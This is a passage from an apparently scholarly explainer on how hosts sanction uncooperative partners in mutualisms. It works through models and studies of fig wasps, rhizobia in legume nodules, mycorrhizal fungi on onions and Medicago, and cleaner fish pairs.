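The result depends strongly on the number of partners in a shared unit. In a unit of three, an uncooperative partner loses its protection only if both neighbours are also uncooperative, so q² replaces q in the formula. The uncooperative type then settles at 18% instead of 3%. The average number of partners per unit can therefore be misleading if some units are much more crowded than others.

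### Pollen-free wasps in four fig species

Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, measured everything in this model except the fitness a wasp loses by cooperating. They put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig. To get the relative success of a pollen-free wasp, they multiplied the relative chance that her fig ripened by the relative number of young in figs that ripened. A pollen-free wasp had 67% of a pollen carrier's success in *F. popenoei*, so S was 0.33, but only 0.14% in *F. citrifolia*.

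To find out how common pollen-free wasps are in the wild, the researchers caught wasps, mostly as they arrived at trees, and looked for pollen under a microscope. The last column of the table is the share of wasps that are alone multiplied by the penalty. A rare pollen-free type could spread if the cost were higher than this value.

| Fig species | Wasps alone in a fig (a) | Penalty when alone (S) | Wild wasps without pollen | Cost needed for the type to spread (aS) |
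|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F. popenoei* | 6.9% | 0.33 | 5% | 0.02 |
| *F. nymphaeifolia* | 24% | 0.84 | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 71% | 0.56 | 1% | 0.40 |
| *F. citrifolia* | 52% | 0.999 | 0.3% | 0.52 |

*F. popenoei* has by far the lowest threshold and the most pollen-free wasps. For the simple model to give 5%, the fitness lost by pollinating would have to be about 0.038. That is plausible, because Jandér and Herre report that wasps spend 2–5% of their time inside a fig depositing pollen. If a wasp could use all that time to lay eggs at her usual rate, the loss would be 0.02 to 0.05. Collecting and carrying pollen could add to it.

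But the agreement is weak support for the model, which is so sensitive to its inputs that it could fit a wide range of observations. At a cost of 0.05, the predicted share of pollen-free wasps in *F. popenoei* is 9% with two wasps in each shared fig and 30% with three. At a cost of 0.02, the predicted share is zero.

In *F. nymphaeifolia*, pollen-free wasps could spread only if pollinating reduced a wasp's reproductive success by at least a fifth. The model therefore predicts no pollen-free wasps, so the few that exist need another explanation. The observed frequency of 0.3% is imprecise because it represents only about four of the 1,422 wasps examined.

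These two species differ in both how often wasps are alone and how severe the penalty is. At a cost of 0.038, either difference would be enough to stop free riders from spreading in *F. nymphaeifolia*. Its penalty would stop them even if only 6.9% of its wasps were alone, and its share of solitary wasps would stop them even if the penalty were as mild as in *F. popenoei*. Comparing the two species therefore cannot show that sharing is the cause.

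The other two species suggest that the penalty matters more. Jandér and Herre found that pollen-free wasps were rarer where sanctions were stronger (r = −0.996, on a logarithmic scale), while their link with the share of solitary wasps was weak (r = −0.46, P = 0.54). With only four species, neither correlation settles the question. *F. obtusifolia* has the most solitary wasps but not the fewest pollen-free ones, although its figure does not differ significantly from those of *F. nymphaeifolia* and *F. citrifolia*.

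These penalties reflect only the number of offspring. Daughters from unpollinated figs are also smaller, and allowing for this raises S from 0.84 to about 0.97 in *F. nymphaeifolia* but only from 0.33 to 0.37 in *F. popenoei*, which widens the gap between the two species.

The wasps that pollinate the two species without detectable sanctions pick up pollen passively, and all 2,151 the researchers examined carried it. These wasps spend no effort on pollination and could hardly avoid it, so they gain nothing by withholding it.

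### When one cooperator gives only partial protection

*Host discrimination in modular mutualisms* (Steidinger and Bever, 2016) models a host with many units, each containing one or more partners. Steidinger's 2015 talk of the same title, on the same model, describes two opposing effects. Cheaters tend to win within a mixed unit because they save the resources that cooperating takes, but cooperators can win between units because the host sends more resources to units that contain them. Which type spreads depends on the balance between these effects.

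Steidinger and Bever found that mixed units can allow both types to persist, but only if the host's reward levels off as the number of cooperators in a unit rises. The simple model above is an extreme case of this, because the first cooperator earns the unit's full reward and a second adds nothing.

To see why this assumption matters, suppose instead that each partner in a pair with one cooperator suffers half the penalty. In a shared unit, a partner that stops cooperating then saves c and increases its own penalty by S/2, whatever its neighbour does. Averaged over solitary and shared units, the uncooperative type does better only if c is greater than S(1 + a)/2. This condition does not depend on the type's frequency, so the type either takes over or disappears.

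A host could also impose the full penalty on any unit that contains an uncooperative partner. The table compares all three rules, again with c = 0.05, S = 0.5 and 7% of partners alone.

| Penalty on a pair with one cooperator | What happens to the uncooperative type |
|---|---|
| None | It spreads when rare and settles at about 3% |
| Half, borne by both partners | It disappears |
| Full, borne by both partners | It disappears unless it already exceeds about 97% |

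The rule that lets the free rider persist is the one most lenient toward its cooperative neighbour. To apply the model to a real host, researchers need to compare units in which none, some and all of the partners cooperate. The experiment with two wasps per fig did this in *F. nymphaeifolia*, but the two trees gave different results on whether one pollen carrier was enough.

Steidinger and Bever also found that hosts must direct more of their resources preferentially as more partners share a unit. The half-penalty rule explains why. In a unit of n partners, one partner's decision changes the unit's output by only 1/n, so a partner gains by cooperating only if the penalty S exceeds nc, where c is the cost of cooperating. If c is 0.05, S must exceed 0.10 with two partners and 0.25 with five.

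When Steidinger and Bever put published fig data into their model, its predictions came close to the proportion of non-pollinating wasps in the wild. This supports the idea that sharing contributes to that proportion, but other processes could produce similar figures.

### How one population could split into two types

The models so far start with a cooperative type and an uncooperative one. In 2010, Maren Friesen and Andrea Mathias instead modelled how the two types could arise. According to Christian and Bever (2018), in *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, Friesen and Mathias found that when mixed infections are more common, less effective symbionts have more chances to exploit better ones, and a single population is more likely to split into the two types.

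Biologists call such a split evolutionary branching. Suppose that all the bacteria in a population fix nitrogen at the same moderate rate. Under some conditions, mutants that fix slightly less and mutants that fix slightly more can both spread, because selection favours them over the moderate majority. Over many generations, the two groups' rates of nitrogen fixation move further apart.

The split need not produce bacteria that fix no nitrogen. An earlier model, *Trade-offs repel temptation* (Mathias and Friesen, 2007), assumed that a strain faces a trade-off between survival and reproduction. This trade-off favors bacteria that fix less nitrogen, but it also limits how far fixation can fall. Gradual evolution could produce two strains that fixed different but still appreciable amounts of nitrogen.

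Complete non-fixers may therefore arise differently. Fujita, Aoki and Kawaguchi (2014), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis*, point out that a defect in a single gene can stop nitrogen fixation at once. Their model allows fixation to change gradually or be lost suddenly. Each plant has a fixed number of nodules, and all its bacteria grow better when the average nodule fixes more nitrogen, but fixing nitrogen slows the growth of the strain that does it.

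In this model, a larger share of mixed nodules always weakens selection for nitrogen fixation, but whether it helps cheaters persist depends on the cost of fixation, which ranges from 0 to 1. In one set of calculations with five nodules per plant, cheaters could persist at a cost of 0.2 only if more than about 22% of nodules were mixed. At a cost of 0.4, they could coexist with cooperators only if fewer than about 21% were mixed.

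In the second result, which applies above 21%, the whole population evolves towards a moderate level of fixation, or towards none if mixing is frequent enough. Cheaters disappear as a separate type because there are no longer full cooperators for them to exploit. Their absence therefore doesn't mean the plant is better off, and a survey that finds no cheaters should also check how much nitrogen the remaining strains fix.

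### When the host has to pay first

A plant must build a nodule or a connection with a fungus before it can detect what its partner supplies. Christian and Bever show that this early investment could support uncooperative partners even if they never share a nodule or fungal connection with a cooperative one.

Their model first gives the plant a single supply of carbon, C. The growth rates of the mutualist (W_M) and the non-mutualist (W_N) are:

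W_M = b(1 − s)C / (k + C) − d

W_N = b(1 − f)C / (k + (1 − f)C) − d

Here b is the highest possible birth rate, d is the death rate, and k is the amount of carbon at which the birth rate reaches half its maximum. The parameter s sets how much cooperating lowers the mutualist's birth rate. The host's fidelity, f, measures how well the host keeps carbon from the non-mutualist. At f = 0 both types can use all the carbon, and at f = 1 the non-mutualist gets none.

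Setting each growth rate to zero gives the least carbon on which each type can survive:

C_M = dk / (b(1 − s) − d)

C_N = dk / ((1 − f)(b − d))

The type that needs less carbon wins, because it can reduce the supply to a level at which the other dies out. For the mutualist to win, C_M must be smaller than C_N, which requires:

f > bs / (b − d)

Suppose that b and k are both 1, the death rate is 0.2 and cooperating lowers the maximum growth rate by 0.1. Fidelity must then exceed 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, for the mutualist to win. At a fidelity of 0.2, the mutualist needs 0.286 units of carbon and the non-mutualist needs 0.313, so the mutualist wins. At a fidelity of 0.1, the non-mutualist needs 0.278 and wins. If the death rate were 0.5, fidelity would have to exceed 0.2.

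Sharing a unit would lower f, because carbon sent to a mixed nodule can reach both strains. Christian and Bever expect fidelity to be higher where symbionts grow in separate places. In the example, a drop in f from 0.2 to 0.1 reverses the outcome.

With a single carbon supply, one type always excludes the other. The two can coexist once the model includes a second supply, which the plant uses to build the association and gives to both types. The non-mutualist competes better for this construction carbon because it puts no resources into helping the plant, while the mutualist competes better for the carbon that the plant allocates later, provided fidelity is above the threshold.

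This example uses the same birth and death rates and costs, a fidelity of 0.5, and one unit of construction carbon. Under Christian and Bever's assumptions about how each type uses up the two supplies, both types persist if the plant also provides between about 0.46 and 0.86 units preferentially. The non-mutualist takes over below that range, and the mutualist takes over above it.

Christian and Bever describe experiments on wild onion that fit the idea that every partner receives a baseline share of the plant's carbon. A non-mutualistic fungus consistently received about 10% of the carbon, while the mutualist's share fell from about 35% to 10% as soil phosphorus rose, presumably because the plant needed the mutualist less. These experiments support both a baseline share and an extra share for mutualists, but they did not follow the fungi long enough to show coexistence.

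### Poor strains that thrive without sharing

Gano-Cohen, Wendlandt and colleagues (2019), in *Interspecific conflict and the evolution of ineffective rhizobia*, found a strain that seems to prosper without free riding. They collected 30 strains from six Californian populations of *Acmispon strigosus*, gave each plant only one strain, and weighed the plants and their nodules after eight weeks. On average, the 26 strains that formed nodules made plants from their own area grow to 7.5 times the weight of plants without bacteria.

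Strain 156 achieved only a threefold increase. Yet it formed 15.4 milligrams of nodules per plant, almost twice the average of 8.0, and was more common than average in its home population. It could not have been free riding, because no better strain was present to support it.

This makes strain 156 a serious candidate for a cheater under a strict definition, which requires a partner to give less than average and reproduce more. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviewed several well-studied partnerships and found many poor partners but very little evidence that any met such a standard.

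The evidence has gaps. Nodule weight, like nodule size in peas, is only an indirect measure of bacterial success. The plants also had no better nodules to favour, so if *Acmispon* compares nodules as peas do, strain 156 might do less well on a plant with several strains. Strain 156 also fixes some nitrogen, since its hosts grew to three times the weight of plants without bacteria.

Across all 26 strains, those that helped plants less tended to be more common in their home populations. This relationship explained only 16–18% of the variation in frequency, and it does not show why the strains were common. Gano-Cohen and colleagues found no link between how much a strain helped the plant and the weight of its nodules. Some poor strains may therefore be common because they do well in the soil or at forming nodules, rather than because the plant treats them better.

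Two strains in their collection came from nodules but formed none of their own in the experiment. The researchers suggest that these strains may have entered the original nodules with another strain. If so, free riding can extend to bacteria that cannot start a nodule.

### Mismatched hosts and plentiful nitrogen

A strain may look uncooperative because researchers tested it on a mismatched host. If it helped a different host, it could persist there without cheating. To check, Gano-Cohen and colleagues also grew every strain on the same two lines of *A. strigosus* and on a related species. Strains that were poor partners for one host were generally poor partners for the others, which is evidence against mismatch as the explanation. But the size of individual nodules depended on the combination of strain and host, so mismatch may still affect how well some bacteria reproduce.

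*MGEs as the MVPs of Partner Quality Variation in Legume-Rhizobium Symbiosis* describes a wider test with other legumes that grow near *A. strigosus*. Most of the ineffective strains could infect at least one of these plants, but only one helped its new host. Mismatch could explain why that strain persists. The others might still benefit from having more hosts to infect.

*Host investment into symbiosis varies among genotypes of the legume Acmispon strigosus* found that sanctions did not weaken when plants received almost as much nitrogen as they could use. Plants from all six populations imposed strong sanctions, although they differed in how much they invested in nodules. Plentiful nitrogen could also have protected poor strains by leading plants to relax their sanctions. A plant that gets enough nitrogen from the soil loses little by feeding bacteria that supply none.

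Field comparisons give no consistent support either. Gano-Cohen and colleagues found that strains from nitrogen-rich sites were no worse for local plants than strains from nitrogen-poor sites, and slightly better for the plants they used to test every strain. They also describe a 22-year fertiliser experiment after which the bacteria helped plants less, but it added about ten times as much nitrogen as their most polluted sites received. At that level, *Acmispon* becomes sickly and forms no nodules.

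Shorter fertiliser treatment had the opposite effect in *Medicago*. According to *Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria*, individual strains from recently fertilised soil helped plants grow more than strains from unfertilised soil. These studies differ in duration, dose and plant species. Ample nitrogen may favour poor strains after decades of heavy fertiliser use, but it is a weak general explanation for their presence in natural soils.

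### Mutation can replace what sanctions remove

Uncooperative partners can also persist without any advantage if mutation keeps producing them. Suppose that mutation makes a fraction μ of cooperators' offspring uncooperative in each generation, and that the penalty costs the uncooperative type a fraction t of its reproductive success. Gains and losses balance when its share of the population is:

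q = μ/t

Jandér and Steidinger (2017), in *Why mutualist partners vary in quality*, compared mutation with an advantage from cheating as explanations for pollen-free wasps. In figs with strong sanctions, reasonable mutation rates could account for these wasps. In figs with weak sanctions, the mutation rates needed were implausibly high if a single gene was responsible, but the advantage needed from cheating was realistic. *Is it sometimes OK to cheat?* (2017), a Smithsonian account of the work, puts three of the four species in the strong-sanction group and one in the weak-sanction group. On this view, most pollen-free wasps in the strong-sanction group are daughters of ordinary pollinators.

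The case against mutation is less clear in the simple model. If carrying no pollen brought no advantage, mutation would have to affect about 1 in 1,600 offspring to keep pollen-free wasps at 0.3% in *F. nymphaeifolia*, and about 1 in 500 to keep them at 5% in *F. popenoei*. The second rate is only about three times the first because the penalty in *F. popenoei* is mild and most wasps there escape it.

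The conclusion therefore depends on the realistic mutation rate. Active pollination requires a series of behaviours, and Jandér and Herre note that skipping any one would leave a fig unpollinated. If different genes control different steps, mutations in any of them could produce pollen-free wasps, so the total rate could be higher than for one gene. In 2010 it was also unknown whether daughters inherit the trait at all. If they do not, neither mutation nor an inherited advantage can explain these wasps. Breeding from wild pollen-free wasps and checking their daughters for pollen would test this directly.

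Mutation and cheating can also act together. The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020) describes a family tree of 85 strains of *Bradyrhizobium*, the bacteria that live with *A. strigosus*. Ineffective strains and strains that form no nodules appeared in many places among the cooperative ones, so the abilities to help the host and to form nodules had been lost repeatedly. The pattern suggests that uncooperative strains arise by mutation, flourish briefly and then disappear. But the researchers sampled close to the plants' roots, so they could have missed strains that succeeded elsewhere in the soil.

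### A fig that imposes no effective sanction

Sanctions can also be too weak to matter. Zhang, Jandér and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of parasitism from mutualism in wasps pollinating the fig*, studied two closely related wasps that breed in *Ficus microcarpa* in Yunnan, China. *Eupristina verticillata* pollinates the fig. The other, an unnamed *Eupristina* species, has lost the body parts and behaviours needed to pollinate, and it sharply reduces the tree's seed production and the spread of its pollen.

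All 15 earlier studies of figs with active pollinators had found sanctions, but Zhang and colleagues found none that effectively penalised the non-pollinator here. The non-pollinator did better than the pollinator whether the two wasps were in separate figs or shared one. It had more young, which *Effective "Host Sanctions" Make Fig Wasp Cheating Rare* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2021) attributes to laying more eggs. It may lay more because it spends no time or energy on pollination (Xishuangbanna Tropical Botanical Garden, 2021).

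The non-pollinator did well in figs it did not share with a pollinator, so free riding cannot be the main reason for its success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lack of sanctions allowed this species to evolve from a pollinating ancestor. It is also possible in principle that the fig lost its sanctions for other reasons after the non-pollinator appeared. Experiments on the living species cannot establish which came first.

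When S is zero, the simple model predicts that the uncooperative type will completely replace the cooperators, however rarely the two share a unit. That has not happened in Yunnan, where pollinators are more abundant during the monsoon and non-pollinators during the rest of the year. The model leaves out these seasonal changes and the harm that losing pollinators would do to the trees on which both wasps depend.

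## Restoring credit by separation, screening and policing

A free rider needs a cooperative neighbour in the same unit to escape the host's sanctions. Separating the two removes that protection without requiring the host to respond more precisely.

### Onions favour the better fungus when the fungi are apart

Mycorrhizal roots are a hard case for sanctions because they have no sealed units like nodules or figs. Arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the most widespread type, exchange nutrients with the plant through arbuscules, which are branching structures inside root cells. Several fungi can occupy the same stretch of root. A single fungus can also form many arbuscules and connect several plants, so, as *From invitation to eviction* points out, the breakdown of one arbuscule does not eliminate the fungus.

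In *Preferential allocation to beneficial symbiont with spatial structure maintains mycorrhizal mutualism*, Bever, Richardson and colleagues (2009) tested the effects of separation. They divided the roots of wild onions between two pots and added fungi to each. One fungus, an undescribed species of *Glomus*, made the onions grow larger, while the other, *Gigaspora margarita*, had no detectable effect on growth. The plants, fungi and soil all came from the same field in North Carolina.

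In the first experiment, each fungus had its own pot. After nine weeks the researchers exposed the leaves to radioactive carbon dioxide for half an hour, then harvested plants at intervals to see where the carbon had gone. Two hours later, more than 80% of it was still in the leaves. Over the next four days, more reached the roots with *Glomus* than the roots with *Gigaspora*, and more reached the *Glomus* threads outside the roots. The two halves of the root system weighed about the same, so extra root growth on the better side did not explain the difference.

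The second experiment lasted six months and measured what the fungi gained. The onions' roots die back at the end of the season, which forces the fungi to produce spores, so the team used total spore volume to measure reproductive success. *Glomus* produced a larger volume when it had its own pot than when both pots contained both fungi, while *Gigaspora* produced more in the mixture. Separating the fungi reversed which one reproduced more successfully.

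A third experiment, with a different onion and two fungi from Indiana prairies, gave a similar but smaller reversal. This time the *Glomus* species was the less helpful fungus, so a general preference for *Glomus* cannot explain both results.

Bever and colleagues infer that onions do not control their carbon at the scale of single arbuscules. But mixing the fungi made the carbon harder to target and also made the fungi compete directly for the same roots. *Gigaspora* could have won that competition even if the plant had some ability to target carbon within a mixed root.

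Fungi in natural soil grow in patches, some only centimetres across, so plants get some separation without doing anything. Ploughing breaks up the patches. Bever and colleagues predict that this favours less helpful microbes, and they cite reports of such fungi and nitrogen-fixing bacteria accumulating under conventional farming. Those fields could also differ in fertiliser and crops, so the reports are weak evidence about ploughing itself. If the prediction is right, a farmer would have to give up some of the benefits of ploughing to preserve the separation.

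### Medicago and the problem of comparing species

A team led by Toby Kiers reported finer control in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis* (2011). MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes the experiments. The researchers gave *Medicago truncatula*, a relative of alfalfa, three closely related fungi. *Glomus intraradices* supplies phosphorus readily, while *G. aggregatum* and *G. custos* supply less. The team then gave the plants carbon dioxide made with a heavy form of carbon. They extracted RNA from the roots and separated it by species to measure how much of that carbon each fungus had received, even when the fungi shared a root system. The RNA of the more cooperative species contained more heavy carbon.

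This does not directly contradict the onion result. The *Medicago* experiment measured carbon, whereas the evidence from mixed onion roots is spore production over a whole season. A fungus could receive more carbon than its neighbour and still produce fewer spores, because supplying phosphorus uses some of that carbon.

Both experiments compared different species, which makes the plant's role hard to isolate. If *G. intraradices* were more active than the other two and took up sugar faster, it would get more of the plant's carbon even if the plant did not respond to phosphorus. Plant biologists call any tissue or organism that draws in carbon a sink, and a stronger sink receives more.

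The *Medicago* team tried to avoid this problem by varying the phosphorus supply to a single species. They grew roots and fungi in dishes with three compartments and gave some fungi extra phosphate. *G. intraradices* received more carbon when it had phosphate to pass on, but *G. aggregatum* did not. *G. aggregatum* stored more of its phosphate in long chains, a form that plants cannot readily use. These results are consistent with the plant responding to the phosphorus it receives. However, extra phosphate may also have made *G. intraradices* more active, and so a stronger sink for carbon.

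Bunn, Corrêa and colleagues (2024) excluded experiments of this second kind from their review, *What determines transfer of carbon from plants to mycorrhizal fungi?*, for that reason. They found 13 papers that compared two or more fungi on the same plant at the same nutrient level. Plants sent more carbon to the more helpful fungus in eight trials but not in seven others. In three more trials, the fungi did not differ in the nutrients they delivered, and four were impossible to judge. None of the studies measured all the carbon a fungus used, including what it breathed out, so none could rule out that the favoured fungus was just the stronger carbon sink.

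Research on how sugar moves out of root cells also leaves this possibility open. The plant proteins known to carry sugar towards the fungus are passive channels, while the fungus actively pumps the sugar in. Bunn and colleagues found no reports that nutrients from the fungus directly regulate the plant's sugar transporters, though they call their conclusions tentative because this research is at an early stage.

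Whether a plant responds to phosphorus or feeds the strongest sink may matter little to the fungi in the short run, since the helpful one gets more carbon either way. It matters a great deal once a fungus appears that is a strong sink and supplies nothing. A plant that responds to phosphorus would send that fungus less carbon, while a plant that feeds the strongest sink would send it more. Researchers could test which of these a plant does by choosing pairs of fungi in which the stronger sink is the poorer supplier.

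### Screening strains before they enter

A host can also reduce sharing by keeping poor partners out. In *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues (2023) looked for this in *Acmispon wrangelianus*, a legume related to the Californian annual of earlier sections. They made red and green versions of eight wild strains of its bacteria, which ranged from useless to very helpful. They then gave each plant either a single strain or one of the 28 possible pairs, and tested every pair with the colours both ways round.

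The poorer strains did worse at three successive stages. First, they formed fewer nodules, whether alone or with a better strain. Second, on plants with two strains, nodules that held only the poorer strain yielded fewer living bacteria. Third, in nodules that held both strains, the poorer one made up a smaller share of the bacteria.

Small differences at each stage multiply. Suppose two strains are equally common in the soil, but the good strain forms four nodules for every one the poor strain forms. If the plant then halves the number of bacteria in the poor strain's nodules, the good strain leaves eight times as many descendants. Neither stage has to be very precise for the two together to have a large effect.

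Screening also helped the plants. To measure this, Montoya and colleagues compared each plant that received two strains with the average for plants that received one or the other:

benefit = (W₁₂ − W̄) / W̄

Here W₁₂ is the shoot weight with both strains, and W̄ is the average of the shoot weights with each strain alone. If plants weigh 0.05 grams with the better strain and 0.03 grams with the worse, W̄ is 0.04. A plant that weighs 0.048 grams with both has a benefit of 0.2, or 20%. The benefit was larger in pairs where the better strain took a larger share of the nodules. The researchers acknowledge that two useless strains, which formed few or no nodules beside better ones, may explain much of this pattern.

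The experiment cannot show that the plant does the screening. Better strains might also compete better for roots, and Montoya and colleagues say that current methods cannot separate the two explanations. The strains' growth rates in culture did not predict how many nodules they formed, which rules out a simple growth advantage but not others, such as swimming ability or toxins that harm rival bacteria. The same doubt applies to the strains' shares of mixed nodules. Those counts came from only two of the eight groups of plants, and the statistical tests compared eight strain averages.

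If the plant does screen its bacteria, it must do so before any nitrogen arrives, so it can respond only to signals such as the molecules that bacteria release to start a nodule. In *Mesorhizobium*, the bacteria in this experiment, many of the genes for those signals lie close to the genes for nitrogen fixation. Bacteria therefore tend to inherit both sets of genes together, and over many generations a certain signal could come to indicate a good fixer.

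The link between a strain's signals and its nitrogen fixation breaks when a mutation disables fixation but leaves the signals intact. The plant cannot distinguish the mutant from its helpful parent by those signals. *Experimental Evolution of Legume Symbionts* concludes that plants do not select for nitrogen fixation at root entry unless it is associated with another trait. In the Mimosa experiment, for instance, Daubech and colleagues found that a Fix+ strain and its *nifH* mutant formed nodules in proportion to their numbers in the inoculum.

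Screening is therefore most useful against established poor strains with recognisable signals, and it does little against new mutants. It can also leave the remaining poor bacteria better protected, because the rarer they are, the more often they share a nodule with a cooperative strain. In the earlier example with 30% two-founder nodules, cutting the uncooperative share of founders from 50% to 20% raises the proportion of uncooperative founders with a cooperative neighbour from 23% to 37%. The plant still needs a way to deal with the poor strains that pass screening.

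A host may also reject partners that would have been just as useful. In *Plant-mediated partner discrimination in ectomycorrhizal mutualisms*, a study of fungi that sheathe root tips instead of forming arbuscules, seedlings with divided roots suppressed one of three fungi whenever another was available, although all three gave the seedlings similar benefits.

### Repeated infection can spread a rare fixer

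Rhizobia return to the soil and infect new plants, so a small advantage in one round of infection can build up over several. Daubech and colleagues used their Mimosa measurements to simulate this. At the start of each simulation, 1% of the bacteria fixed nitrogen. The simulated plants formed nodules for a set number of days, and a bacterium drawn at random started each nodule. All the bacteria from the nodules then went into a common pool that infected the next plants.

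With 20 plants and four cycles of 42 days, the fixers survived in 89 of 100 runs, and in each of those 89 they ended up as more than 85% of the population.

The 11 failures were mostly due to chance in the first cycle, because a strain that forms no nodules then is lost. If 20 plants form 220 nodules in total, the chance that a strain at 1% starts none of them is 0.99²²⁰, or about 11%. More plants or longer cycles produce more nodules, which improves the strain's odds. Plants that lack nitrogen also keep forming nodules for longer, which gives a rare fixer more chances. When the fixers started at 0.1%, they needed more plants or longer cycles to do as well.

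Cycle length also matters because the penalty in the model begins when a nodule is 17 days old. So with 14-day cycles the two strains did equally well, and chance alone determined which became more common.

Daubech and colleagues then tested this on real plants. They inoculated 20 Mimosa plants with a mixture containing about 1% Fix+ bacteria, crushed all the nodules after 35 days and used the contents to inoculate the next 20 plants. After four cycles, nearly all the bacteria were Fix+. With 21-day cycles the increase was slower, as the model had predicted. The experiment makes the result much more convincing than the simulation alone, because the model appears to penalise Fix− bacteria more harshly than the measurements show. With the published values, a Fix− nodule in the model loses at least 70% of its bacteria every day after day 17, yet real Fix− nodules still held about five million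 living bacteria at day 35.

Other conditions also favoured the fixers. In the model, fixing nitrogen puts the bacteria at no net disadvantage, because the team had found no difference between the strains at 14 days. Each nodule also has a single founder, so free riding cannot occur. In both the model and the experiment, the bacteria passed almost straight from one plant to the next, without a long period in the soil where other abilities might matter more.

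Repeated infection magnifies any existing advantage, including a free rider's. If fixers leave ten times as many descendants per bacterium in each cycle, they go from 1% of the population to 9%, 50% and then 91% in three cycles. If free riders leave 1.5 times as many descendants as fixers, they go from 1% to about 37% in ten cycles, assuming their advantage does not shrink as they spread. Repeated infection can therefore restore credit only where the average penalty across shared and unshared nodules already outweighs what the uncooperative strain gains by not fixing nitrogen. Mimosa meets that condition because its penalty also reaches Fix− bacteria inside shared nodules.

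### When one partner punishes another

Sometimes a partner can tell who cheated even if the host's response affects everyone. The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. It prefers to eat the clients' mucus, which harms them, and a client often swims off after such a bite. Cleaners often work in pairs, a male and a smaller female, and when the client leaves, both lose their meal although only one took the mucus. The joint visit is a shared unit, so the client's departure is a whole-unit sanction.

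Bshary, Grutter and colleagues (2008), in *Pairs of cooperating cleaner fish provide better service quality than singletons*, modelled how often cleaners should cheat. A client in the model leaves after half of all cheating bites, so it puts up with two bites on average before it goes. A lone cleaner therefore chooses how long to feed on parasites before those bites end the visit. Parasites become harder to find as the visit goes on, so at some point it pays to take the mucus and wait for the next client. The best length of visit, t, satisfies:

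g′(t) = (g(t) + 2b) / (t + t₀)

Here g(t) is the food from parasites eaten by time t, b is the value of a bite of mucus, and t₀ is the wait between clients. The left side is the rate at which the cleaner is finding parasites, and the right side is its average rate of gain over the visit and the wait that follows. The cleaner should stay while the left side is larger.

Two cleaners that work for their joint gain still get only two bites between them, but they find parasites faster. If a pair searches 1 + a times as fast as a single fish, the equation for the pair is the same as for one fish whose wait is 1 + a times as long. A longer wait makes it worth removing more parasites before cheating, so a cooperating pair should give the client better service than a lone cleaner.

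However, each fish can do better by taking the bite first. If both try to maximise their own gain, the model has a stable outcome in which they bite immediately and remove no parasites. When a bite of mucus is worth little, there is a second stable outcome in which they do some cleaning, but provide worse service than a cooperating pair.

Real pairs cooperated when Bshary and colleagues watched 12 of them in Egypt and counted jolts, the sudden movements that clients make when a cleaner cheats. Clients jolted less often with a pair than the sum of the rates for the male and the female alone would predict, and the females accounted for most of the improvement. Credit was hard to assign here too, because the observers could not tell which fish had caused 32% of the 1,296 jolts. They divided those evenly between the sexes, which would tend to hide a difference between males and females, so the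 even split is unlikely to explain the difference they found.

In an aquarium experiment, researchers offered ten male-female pairs of cleaner fish a plate with eight flake items and two pieces of prawn. The cleaners preferred prawn, but eating it counted as cheating, and the researchers removed the plate as soon as either fish ate a piece. In pairs, the fish ate about half as much prawn per flake as they did alone, and the males ate about 70% of it. The male chased the female in a median of 100% of trials when she had eaten the prawn, and still chased her in 50% when he had eaten it himself.

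Bshary and colleagues suggest that the chasing may work as punishment. Males chase more often after the female cheats, which supports this, but they also chase after cheating themselves, so the penalty is not very precise. Because the experiment did not prevent males from chasing, it cannot show that chasing made the females cooperate. A female might hold back simply because a larger fish is next to her. The later review *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* accepts the punishment explanation. *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* adds that a female's behaviour depends on which male she is with, and raises the possibility that a male loses something himself by harming a regular mate.

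This kind of policing works in only one direction, because the female cannot easily chase a larger male. Males cheated about twice as often as females during joint visits. Such policing also requires a partner that notices the cheating, is harmed by it and is strong enough to retaliate. Bacteria in separate plant cells of a nodule have no obvious way to meet those conditions.

Partners can affect each other's contributions even without punishment. Bunn and colleagues describe three studies in which a fungus delivered more nutrients when it shared a plant with a more generous fungus than when alone. Competition for the plant's carbon could produce this effect if the plant rewards the better supplier.

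### When precision is worth its cost

A more precise response lets a host feed good partners without also feeding bad ones. Bever (2015), in *Preferential allocation, physio-evolutionary feedbacks, and the stability and environmental patterns of mutualism*, models how much that saves. As in Christian and Bever's model, every fungus gets some carbon at the start, and the plant's fidelity, f, determines how much of a later supply, C, it keeps from the uncooperative fungus. In a simplified version, where cooperating lowers growth by the same proportion c on both supplies, the two fungi's growth rates are:

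W_coop = (1 − c)(1 + C)

W_uncoop = 1 + (1 − f)C

The cooperative fungus does better only if f is greater than c and the plant sends more than:

C = c / (f − c)

If cooperating reduces growth by 10% and fidelity is 0.5, the plant has to send 0.25 units. At a fidelity of 0.2 it has to send 1 unit, and at 0.1 no amount is enough. Raising fidelity therefore helps most when it is only slightly above the fraction of growth lost to cooperating. Further increases reduce the amount the plant has to send by less and less.

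The plant's own gain also depends on how many of its units are mixed. Let m be the share of units that are mixed, and L what the uncooperative partner in a mixed unit costs the host. Let w be the part of that loss that a whole-unit penalty already prevents, after subtracting what the host gives up by starving the cooperative partner too. If precision costs k per unit, it is worth having when:

mL(1 − w) > k

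Suppose L, the loss per mixed nodule, is 1, and penalizing the whole nodule prevents half of it. More precise sanctions could then prevent at most a further 0.075 of loss per nodule if 15% of nodules are mixed, but only 0.003 if 0.6% are.

The loss L may often be small. The onions gained nothing from *Gigaspora*, but they grew no worse with it than with no fungus. Bunn and colleagues combined results from 43 papers on shaded plants, which should be short of carbon, and found that plants with mycorrhizal fungi still grew more than plants without them. This suggests that feeding the fungi did not hold the plants back. It does not show that a useless fungus is harmless, because most of the fungi may have supplied enough nutrients to make up for the carbon they took, and the analysis could not detect slower effects on the plants' reserves.

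In figs, a precise penalty might benefit the tree little for a different reason. On the larger tree in the two-wasp experiment, a second pollen carrier did not clearly increase the number of seeds, so that tree lost few seeds, if any, when a pollen-free wasp accompanied a carrier.

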